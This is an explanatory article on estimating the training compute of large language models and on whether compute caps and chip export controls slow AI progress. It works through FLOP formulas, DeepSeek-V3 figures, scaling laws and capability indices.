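# How much compute it takes to train or distil an AI model of a given capability, and whether compute caps slow progress

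## Compute, capability and the argument for a cap

Compute is the calculation that computer chips carry out to develop or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Along with data, methods and skilled staff, it is one of the main inputs to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has also become a tool of policy. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and several proposals made in 2026 would limit how much compute American AI labs may use to make their models more capable. These measures all rest on the assumption that a lab with less compute reaches a given level of capability later than it otherwise would, or never reaches it.

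### Total operations and chip capacity

The word "compute" refers to two different measurements. One is the total calculation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The other is the speed of a chip, or of a building full of chips, in FLOP per second. The total for a run is the number of chips times the speed of each times the running time, minus the operations lost while chips sit idle.

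Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. Running at full speed for 100 days, they would complete about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under the 10^26 FLOP at which some laws on frontier AI begin to apply. A lab with a tenth as many chips could in principle complete the same run in 1,000 days. A limit on chips therefore slows a lab down, whereas a limit on total operations rules out the run however long the lab waits.

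In policy debates, "compute" often means chips. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, used it for the AI chips that companies gather by the hundreds of thousands. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four practical reasons why chips attract regulators: outsiders can detect large stocks of them, sellers can withhold them, anyone can count them in fairly objective units, and their supply chain passes through only a few bottlenecks. Data and algorithms lack this combination.

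### How a lab makes a language model

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The model handles text in tokens, pieces that are often about the length of a short word. In many current designs, the model uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token. The compute needed for training depends on the number of active parameters, because the chips do not have to calculate with the rest.

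In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence, which other techniques then harness. Pretraining loss is the model's error when it predicts text held out from training, so a lower loss means better prediction.

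Everything after pretraining is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, credits the RL stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Until 2023 labs mainly scaled up pretraining. In 2024 they also began scaling up RL that trains models to reason step by step, according to Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

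Besides the final training run, labs use compute for experiments, data generation and failed runs, which together make up their research compute. In the same essay, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei illustrated the difference with the Chinese company DeepSeek. It had put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million, while press reports said it had 50,000 advanced chips, worth on the order of $1 billion.

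Distillation is another way to train a capable model. A lab sends a large number of prompts to an existing model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The student benefits from the money the teacher's developer spent to make those answers possible. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

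### A yardstick for capability

Estimating how much compute a given capability takes requires first defining the level of capability. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a standard set of test problems with a scoring rule, but any single benchmark becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, close to the practical ceiling of about 93% that errors in the questions impose. By then the test could hardly distinguish between leading models.

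The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this. According to the *Overview* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. It uses the results of models tested on more than one benchmark to work out how hard each benchmark is. The underlying method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write, though Epoch AI holds full rights over the index.

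Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ, so a rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the table of scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.

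The calculation includes no assumption about training compute, so if ECI rises with compute, that is a finding and not a result of how the scale was built. As a single number, ECI averages over real differences, so two models with equal scores may be good at quite different things.

Pretraining loss is the main alternative, and Pachocki proposes it as a common measure across developers. But it can miss large capability gains made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL.

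Once a measure of capability is chosen, a scaling law can relate it to compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or performance from the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods shift this curve. If a new technique halves the compute needed for a given result, the lab reaches 40% for $5 million.

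Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute is needed to reach a fixed capability with the methods and data available at the time. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. For example, a training run that uses 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of the reference date has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

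### The argument for limiting a rival's compute

Amodei wrote the January 2025 essay just after DeepSeek's models had cast doubt on the assumption that American labs were far ahead. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, restates and revises the case. Both texts concern US chip controls on China, but the reasoning applies to any rival and has three premises.

1. **Capability needs compute.** Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic adds that talent, data and good algorithms all matter, but cannot make up for insufficient compute.
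2. **The rival cannot get enough compute by other means.** It would have to make the chips itself, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Amodei judged that a country might hide $1 billion of such activity but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that China's own chips would not compete with American ones any time soon.
3. **Better methods and copying will not fill the gap.** The leader also finds or adopts better methods, and spends the savings on a more capable model. Anthropic argues further that finding new methods takes compute for experiments, and that even distillation requires a minimum amount.

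If all three hold, limiting the rival's compute lengthens the lag between a leading lab reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it. Anthropic estimates that the American lead is "at least several months" and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028.

The argument changed between the two texts. In January 2025 Amodei treated smuggling as too small to matter at the scale that counted, and took no position on reports of distillation. By May 2026 Anthropic was saying that Chinese labs had stayed close because of their researchers' talent and because of smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. The second and third premises had become conditional on the US government closing those channels. On this account, the small gap between the two countries' models reflects evasion and so does not count against the controls. That may be correct, but only if evasion and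 copying contributed a good deal, which would have to be measured.

Anthropic has a commercial stake in the answer. It sells access to the models it accuses rivals of copying, and Chinese labs compete with it for customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. The Decoder noted that the May paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls.

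Part of the reasoning has support from outside the labs. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead in compute speeds up research because it allows more experiments and more AI systems to do researchers' work.

### The argument against

Critics point to how quickly methods improve. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability fell by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost a little over $6 million in two years, well within reach of a lab with few chips. Amodei replies that the leader will have better models by then. This is a good answer if the aim is to stay ahead, but a weaker one if the concern is a particular capability, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could use, because the rival still acquires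 it later.

Copying an existing model can shorten the time it takes others to match its capability. Distillation transfers some of the teacher's capability without repeating all of its training, and theft would transfer the whole model. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one participant objected that China could steal the first such models almost at once. Another accepted this but doubted that China would have enough chips to run a stolen model on a competitive scale.

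A limit could also defeat its own purpose. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently. Scarcity also gives a rival a reason to build its own chip industry. Amodei disputed the claim about efficiency, arguing that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. If he is right, DeepSeek's early success is weak evidence for either side about what a lab can do under a tight limit.

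### Three kinds of cap

The case for a cap no longer concerns only foreign rivals. By September 2026, Amodei also wanted the leading American labs to slow down so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still favoured the chip controls on China. A compute cap can limit any of three things, depending on its purpose.

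A cap on **the operations in one training run** sets a maximum number of FLOP for a single model. The lab can still do as many smaller runs and experiments as its chips allow. The cap's effect depends on whether the count includes post-training and generating training data.

Export controls limit the chips a developer can use. A cap on chips leaves less compute for everything the developer does, including research, training and serving customers, and the developer decides what to give up.

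One kind of cap limits the percentage of a developer's compute that goes to capabilities research and development (R&D), as defined in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). The developer keeps its chips but must put most of them to other uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities R&D and 19% to serving customers. Under its example cap, the R&D share falls to 19% and the customer share rises to 51%. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* limits capabilities R&D indirectly, through minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for published safety research, for instance 70% and 25%.

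In these proposals, "capabilities R&D" covers training runs as well as research compute. Its boundary is disputable because much safety work also makes models more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, so that companies could not escape the cap by relabelling their projects.

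### The estimates that decide the question

The disagreement is about a few quantities, including the compute behind a leading model, the capability gained from a tenfold increase in compute, and the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. If a tenfold increase adds little capability, a cap would hold the capped lab back only slightly. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model once the methods available to it have become ten times as efficient, so the rate of efficiency improvement largely determines how long the rival takes to catch up to that model.

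That calculation assumes that the rival obtains the better methods. Whether it does depends on how freely they spread and how much research compute a lab needs to discover them itself. For distillation, the important figures are the share of compute that a student model saves and how close it comes to its teacher's capability. No scaling law can predict the supply of chips through smuggling, foreign data centres and domestic factories. The best evidence on that supply comes from the chip controls on China.

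## Counting the compute in a training run

AI labs usually keep the compute of their training runs secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders can estimate it with a method that starts by multiplying the model's active parameters by the number of tokens it was trained on, or with one that starts from the chips used in the run. An analyst with the figures for both methods can check the two estimates against each other.

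### Counting from the model

The standard formula is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived it from the computation a model does on a single token.

1. The model predicts the next token, in what engineers call the forward pass. The chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations per parameter.
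2. The training program works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. At every layer it has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the numbers that entered the layer. This backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, or 4 operations per parameter.
3. Adding the two passes gives 6 operations per parameter for each token. Multiplying by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives the total for the run.

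A model with 100 billion active parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula leaves out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers at the start. It also leaves out part of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, because that part grows with the length of the text. That part was a small share of the total compute in the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, most of which read 1,024 tokens at a time.

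The omission causes a larger error on longer texts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the training operations per token for several models on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The result for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model is 2,448 billion, against 2,430 billion from the formula. For DeepSeek-V3 it is 250 billion against 222 billion. The gap is widest for DeepSeek-V2, at 155 billion against 126 billion. An error of up to a fifth matters little when a lab has not published its parameter or token counts.

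### Which parameters and tokens to count

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In each of DeepSeek-V3's expert layers, a token goes to 8 of 256 selectable experts, plus one that handles every token, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token. Using the total in the formula would make the compute estimate 18 times too high. This mistake is easy to make because developers often advertise the total.

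The token count includes repeats. If a lab has 10 trillion tokens of text and goes through them twice, the model trains on 20 trillion tokens and the compute doubles.

Labs can also resume pretraining, which means training an existing pretrained model on more text instead of starting again for each release. If the original run took 10^25 FLOP and the extra training added 2 × 10^24, the total for the new release is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Either the total or the added amount can correctly be called the release's training compute, so an estimate should make clear whether it includes the original run.

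Several releases may share one pretraining run. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Anthropic published in December 2026, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pretraining loss of 0.279. Equal losses are consistent with a shared base model but do not prove it. If the three share a base, counting a full pretraining run for each would overstate the compute used to train them almost threefold.

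### Adding reinforcement learning

In RL, the model first has to generate its attempts. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 operations per active parameter. Training on that token takes another 6. Each token the lab trains on therefore takes about 8 operations per active parameter in total, and each token it discards takes about 2.

For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, generating a trillion tokens of attempts and training on all of them would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute used for its pretraining. Using other models to grade the attempts takes more compute. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts a lab generated or discarded, so the RL part of an estimate is usually less reliable than the pretraining part.

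RL also uses chips less efficiently. Zhao and colleagues explain that generating text one token at a time leaves a chip waiting for data from its memory, and that generation speed is a bottleneck in RL because it needs so many samples. A chip therefore performs fewer operations in an hour of generation than in an hour of pretraining, so applying a pretraining utilisation rate to RL hours will overestimate the compute used.

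### Counting from the hardware

The formula for chips is:

training FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

1. Find the number of chips that worked on the run. This may be smaller than the lab's total stock.
2. Look up the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, for the number format that the lab used.
3. Multiply by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.
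4. Multiply by the length of the run in seconds.

Utilisation is well below 100% even in a well-engineered run. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion FLOP per second on each chip that trained DeepSeek-V3, which they give as 38.94% of the peak, implying a peak of about 989 trillion. Some of the loss occurred because chips stood idle for about 2 of the roughly 20 seconds in each training step, waiting for others to finish their part. Communication also reduced utilisation by occupying up to 20 of the processing units on each chip.

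Measured utilisation also depends on which operations are counted. A model predicting the next token cannot use later ones, so about half of the grid of token pairs in attention is empty. Some engineers count operations for the whole grid anyway, which gives 432 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 43.73% for the same DeepSeek run.

Number precision has a larger effect. The BF16 format stores each number in 16 bits, while FP8 uses 8. Shorter numbers are faster to process, and in theory FP8 doubles the speed of the chips DeepSeek used. DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix calculations in FP8 and kept a few sensitive parts, such as attention, in longer formats. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss with FP8 differed from the loss with BF16 by less than 0.25% (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

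Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers does not change the number of operations, because a multiplication counts as one operation in either format. Chips perform the 8-bit operations faster. FP8 therefore helps a lab with a limited number of chips, but does not let it do more training under a limit on operations per run.

The peak speed and the utilisation rate must refer to the same number format. Zhao and colleagues calculated their 39% against the BF16 peak, even though most of the work was in FP8. Against the FP8 peak, utilisation would be about 19%, so combining that peak with the 39% would double the estimated compute.

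### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to compare the two counts. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. From the model, the compute is:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia reduced to comply with regulations. Its peak speed in BF16 is the same 989 trillion FLOP per second. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives the speed that each chip must have sustained:

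(3.3 × 10^24) / (9.6 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second

This is about 35% of the BF16 peak, a believable rate for a large run. The fuller count of 250 billion operations per token raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the implied utilisation to 39%, which matches the rate Zhao and colleagues measured.

An outside calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a similar answer. Using general formulas and a slightly smaller dataset of 13.4 trillion tokens, it estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for the full training.

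These checks support the claim that about 2.8 million H800 hours were enough to train this model. They cannot rule out that DeepSeek used more. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but the token and hour counts come only from DeepSeek.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The widely quoted cost of V3, $5.576 million, is DeepSeek's count of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training.

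The $2 price is an assumption, not a price DeepSeek paid. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* uses a lower price for compute and gets $2.9 million for a run of nearly the same size. Chip-hours are therefore better than dollars for comparing labs.

DeepSeek noted that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 series of models, but the calculation counts only $10,000 for post-training and leaves out the cost of training the R1 models.

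### How many chips a run takes

The hardware formula can also predict how large a run a given stock of chips allows. Suppose a lab has 10,000 H100s, runs them in BF16 for 90 days and achieves 40% utilisation:

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

To reach 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days, the lab would need about 32,500 H100s. At 30% utilisation it would need about 43,000, and at 50% about 26,000. If FP8 delivered its full theoretical doubling of speed, the original 32,500 would fall to about 16,000.

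The lab could also keep its 10,000 chips and wait about 290 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that leading training runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but judged runs of much more than a year unlikely, because a lab that starts later can use newer chips and better methods. A 10^26 FLOP run that must finish within a year needs at least 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, running at the speed it achieved for V3, would take about four years.

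Outsiders can sometimes count the chips in a data centre, but not how many of them were used to train a particular model. A lab may use some of the chips for other jobs. It may also spread a training run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

### How outside estimates go wrong

Most leading labs don't publish parameter and token counts or chip counts and running times, so outsiders have to infer them. One way is to reason from a related model. Epoch AI put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4. It then reasoned that Claude Opus 4, as a larger model, must have taken more, and might be on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It estimated 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4, a range it labels speculative. Any error in the Sonnet figure would probably carry over to the Opus estimate.

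Another way to estimate compute is to infer it from benchmark scores, since a stronger model probably took more. This works badly when labs differ in efficiency. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes Grok 4 as pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet not markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, so the difference in scale would not have been clear from performance alone.

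A third approach is to extrapolate from past growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used over 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027. An analyst extending the trend would have expected the leading models of 2026 to use well over 10^26 FLOP.

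On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the 2020 work behind the factor of 6, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less compute than that. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and that publishing the information hurt the company competitively.

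*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes post-training and RL as well as pretraining. A large amount of uncounted RL therefore does not explain the low number.

### What Nesov revised

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI models and hardware on LessWrong, revised an earlier guess in reply to backslashN the next day. The guess concerned the Opus 4 series, large Claude models that preceded Opus 5. Nesov had put their initial pretraining at 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8. The revision changed several assumptions:

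| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilisation when serving the model | 60–70% | about 40% |

Estimating compute from the model's size and training data gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for 650 billion parameters and 78 trillion tokens, or 120 tokens per parameter. The revised figures give 27 trillion tokens and about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. On a multiplicative scale, roughly half the reduction in compute comes from the smaller model. Nesov ties the number of tokens to the number of parameters, so a lower parameter estimate reduces both. The other half comes from using fewer tokens per parameter.

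The hardware-based estimate falls by the same factor of four, because both the number of chips and their speed are halved. With 90 days of training and 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s running in FP8 complete about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and 25,000 running in BF16 complete about 7.7 × 10^25. Nesov had expected Anthropic to use FP8 partly because it is 4.4 times as fast as BF16 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, compared with twice as fast on H100s.

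The utilisation rate in the last row of the table does not directly affect the training count. Nesov was also estimating the cost of serving the model to customers. A smaller model should be cheaper to serve, so Nesov lowered the assumed utilisation to keep the company's profit margin plausible.

The revised pretraining estimate is compatible with the disclosure, since it leaves about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for RL and other post-training before the total reaches 10^26. But this does not confirm the details, because Nesov changed several uncertain quantities to satisfy a single upper limit, and other combinations would satisfy it too. For example, pretraining a model with 350 billion active parameters on 100 tokens per parameter would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

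### The largest models may exceed 10^26

The disclosure covers most of the Claude models released in 2026. Nesov thinks it probably applies to Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly to Opus 5.0. Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Opus 5.5 probably did. Nesov's working assumption for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16.

The assumed number of tokens per parameter also affects estimates for these models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* suggested that Mythos might be one of the first models large enough to make good use of 10^27 FLOP, assuming 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. At 60 tokens per parameter, a model of the same size would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

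Anthropic has delayed a still larger pretraining run to January 2027. Nesov expects it to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16, whereas the earlier expectation for a frontier model of 2027 was 6 × 10^27 in FP8. The revised number is still more than ten times the level that most 2026 models stayed below, so the disclosure does not mean Anthropic has stopped building larger models.

Resumed pretraining and distillation make some of these totals ambiguous. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may be an earlier model pretrained further on material from Mythos 5. If so, its own run could be fairly small even though it benefited from a much larger one. Whether to count part of the teacher's compute in the student's total is a matter of convention.

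The disclosure also provides little evidence about other labs' compute. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he has no access to their figures. OpenAI or Google could have used several times as much compute to train a model of similar capability.

### Estimates for US and Chinese models

The estimates below differ in quality as well as size. "High precision", "low precision" and "speculative" are Epoch AI's own labels.

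| Model and developer | Training FLOP | Basis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, China) | 3.3–3.7 × 10^24 | Calculated from company figures; the higher value uses the fuller count per token |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance, China) | 2.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision; from parameters and dataset size |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google, US) | 5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision; from benchmark scores and hardware details |
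| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, US) | 5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, US) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative; range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Later Claude Opus 4 models (Anthropic, US) | about 7.5 × 10^25 | Calculated from Nesov's revised assumptions; initial pretraining only |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Anthropic, US) | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's working assumption |
| Grok 3 (xAI, US) | over 10^26 | Epoch AI |
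| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI; the largest training run in its data |

The entry for Opus 4 predates the disclosure, which covers only models released in 2026. Anthropic could have used more compute to train that model than its successors. But if most of the stronger models that followed took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the upper half of Epoch AI's range now looks less likely.

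Such ranges limit what anyone can conclude from comparing two labs. Epoch AI's range for Opus 4 implies that it took between 15 and 60 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, so the fourfold difference between the ends of that range equals about ten months of growth. An analyst measuring a lag of several months from training compute alone could therefore be wrong by more than the lag.

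## Relating training compute to capability

Predicting capability from a FLOP count takes two steps. A scaling law predicts pretraining loss from pretraining compute, and a second relationship predicts benchmark scores from that loss. The first step works well, but the second has become unreliable since labs began putting large amounts of compute into RL, which raises scores but barely changes the loss.

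### From compute to loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model given the first three words assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss on that word. The loss on a whole text, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all its tokens. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

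In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find out how loss depends on size and data. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
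- A and α describe the loss due to the model's limited size. A sets how large it is, and α how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of data.

The last two terms together are the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

A lab with a fixed compute budget C has to trade size against data, because C ≈ 6ND. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss:

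1. Replace D in the formula with C / 6N, so that the loss depends only on N.
2. Set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives αA / N^α = βB / D^β. At that point, making the model 1% larger gains exactly as much as the matching cut in data loses.
3. Solve for N and D. N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)).

If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half, so a lab with more compute should increase model size and training data in roughly the same proportion. For ten times the compute, the 2020 scaling-law paper that the factor of 6 comes from had instead recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data.

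DeepMind tested the new rule on two models with similar training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most benchmarks. Epoch AI gives Chinchilla an ECI score of 111 and Gopher 104, though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

### The 2024 correction and a tenfold increase

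Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a budget like Chinchilla's, these constants imply about 90 tokens per parameter, while the paper's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the original fitting program, which had stopped before it reached the best answer. They recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper, repeated the fit and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the formula agrees with the ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

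The corrected formula predicts the following for three compute-optimal runs:

| Training FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 | 74 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.156 | 1.973 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 780 billion | 12.8 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. (The original constants give 30%, so the correction changes this prediction much less than it changes the choice of model size.) The first tenfold increase lowers the total loss by 0.053 and the second by 0.035. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute.

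### Why labs train smaller models for longer

The compute-optimal split minimises training compute but does not account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards. A smaller model takes less compute to serve and to train with RL.

Under the corrected formula, a model half the compute-optimal size needs about 2.5 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. Training it takes 26% more compute, but serving each token takes half as much. Shrinking the model further raises training compute steeply, to about 4.5 times the minimum at a quarter of the optimal size.

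Labs now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, and Meta's Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900. An analyst who assumes that a lab followed the 2022 rule of 20 tokens per parameter will therefore overestimate the size of its model for a given compute budget.

The constants are also specific to DeepMind's dataset, its way of dividing text into tokens and its dense models, so they cannot predict the loss of a mixture-of-experts model trained on different text. Labs therefore fit their own curves. *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, describes how a team trains a series of small models, extrapolates the curve, and commits up to a year of computing time based on the result.

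### From loss to benchmark scores

A small change in loss can make a large difference on a task with many steps. Suppose a model has to get 100 steps right in a row. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes the task 5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Scores can therefore stay near zero through several increases in compute and then rise quickly.

Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the correct text, but a multiple-choice score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. This makes the score harder to predict from loss. Researchers used small models to predict how models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would score on eight tests. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four of the tests and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four.

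Combining many tests, as the ECI does, averages out some of these irregularities. Comparing models from the same family, trained in the same way, then gives a rough idea of how much capability increases with compute. Meta trained all its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version took ten times the compute of the 7-billion version. Epoch AI scores them at 114 and 94, a difference of 19 points when calculated before rounding. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters took about 50 times the compute and added 12 points, or about 7 points per tenfold increase in compute.

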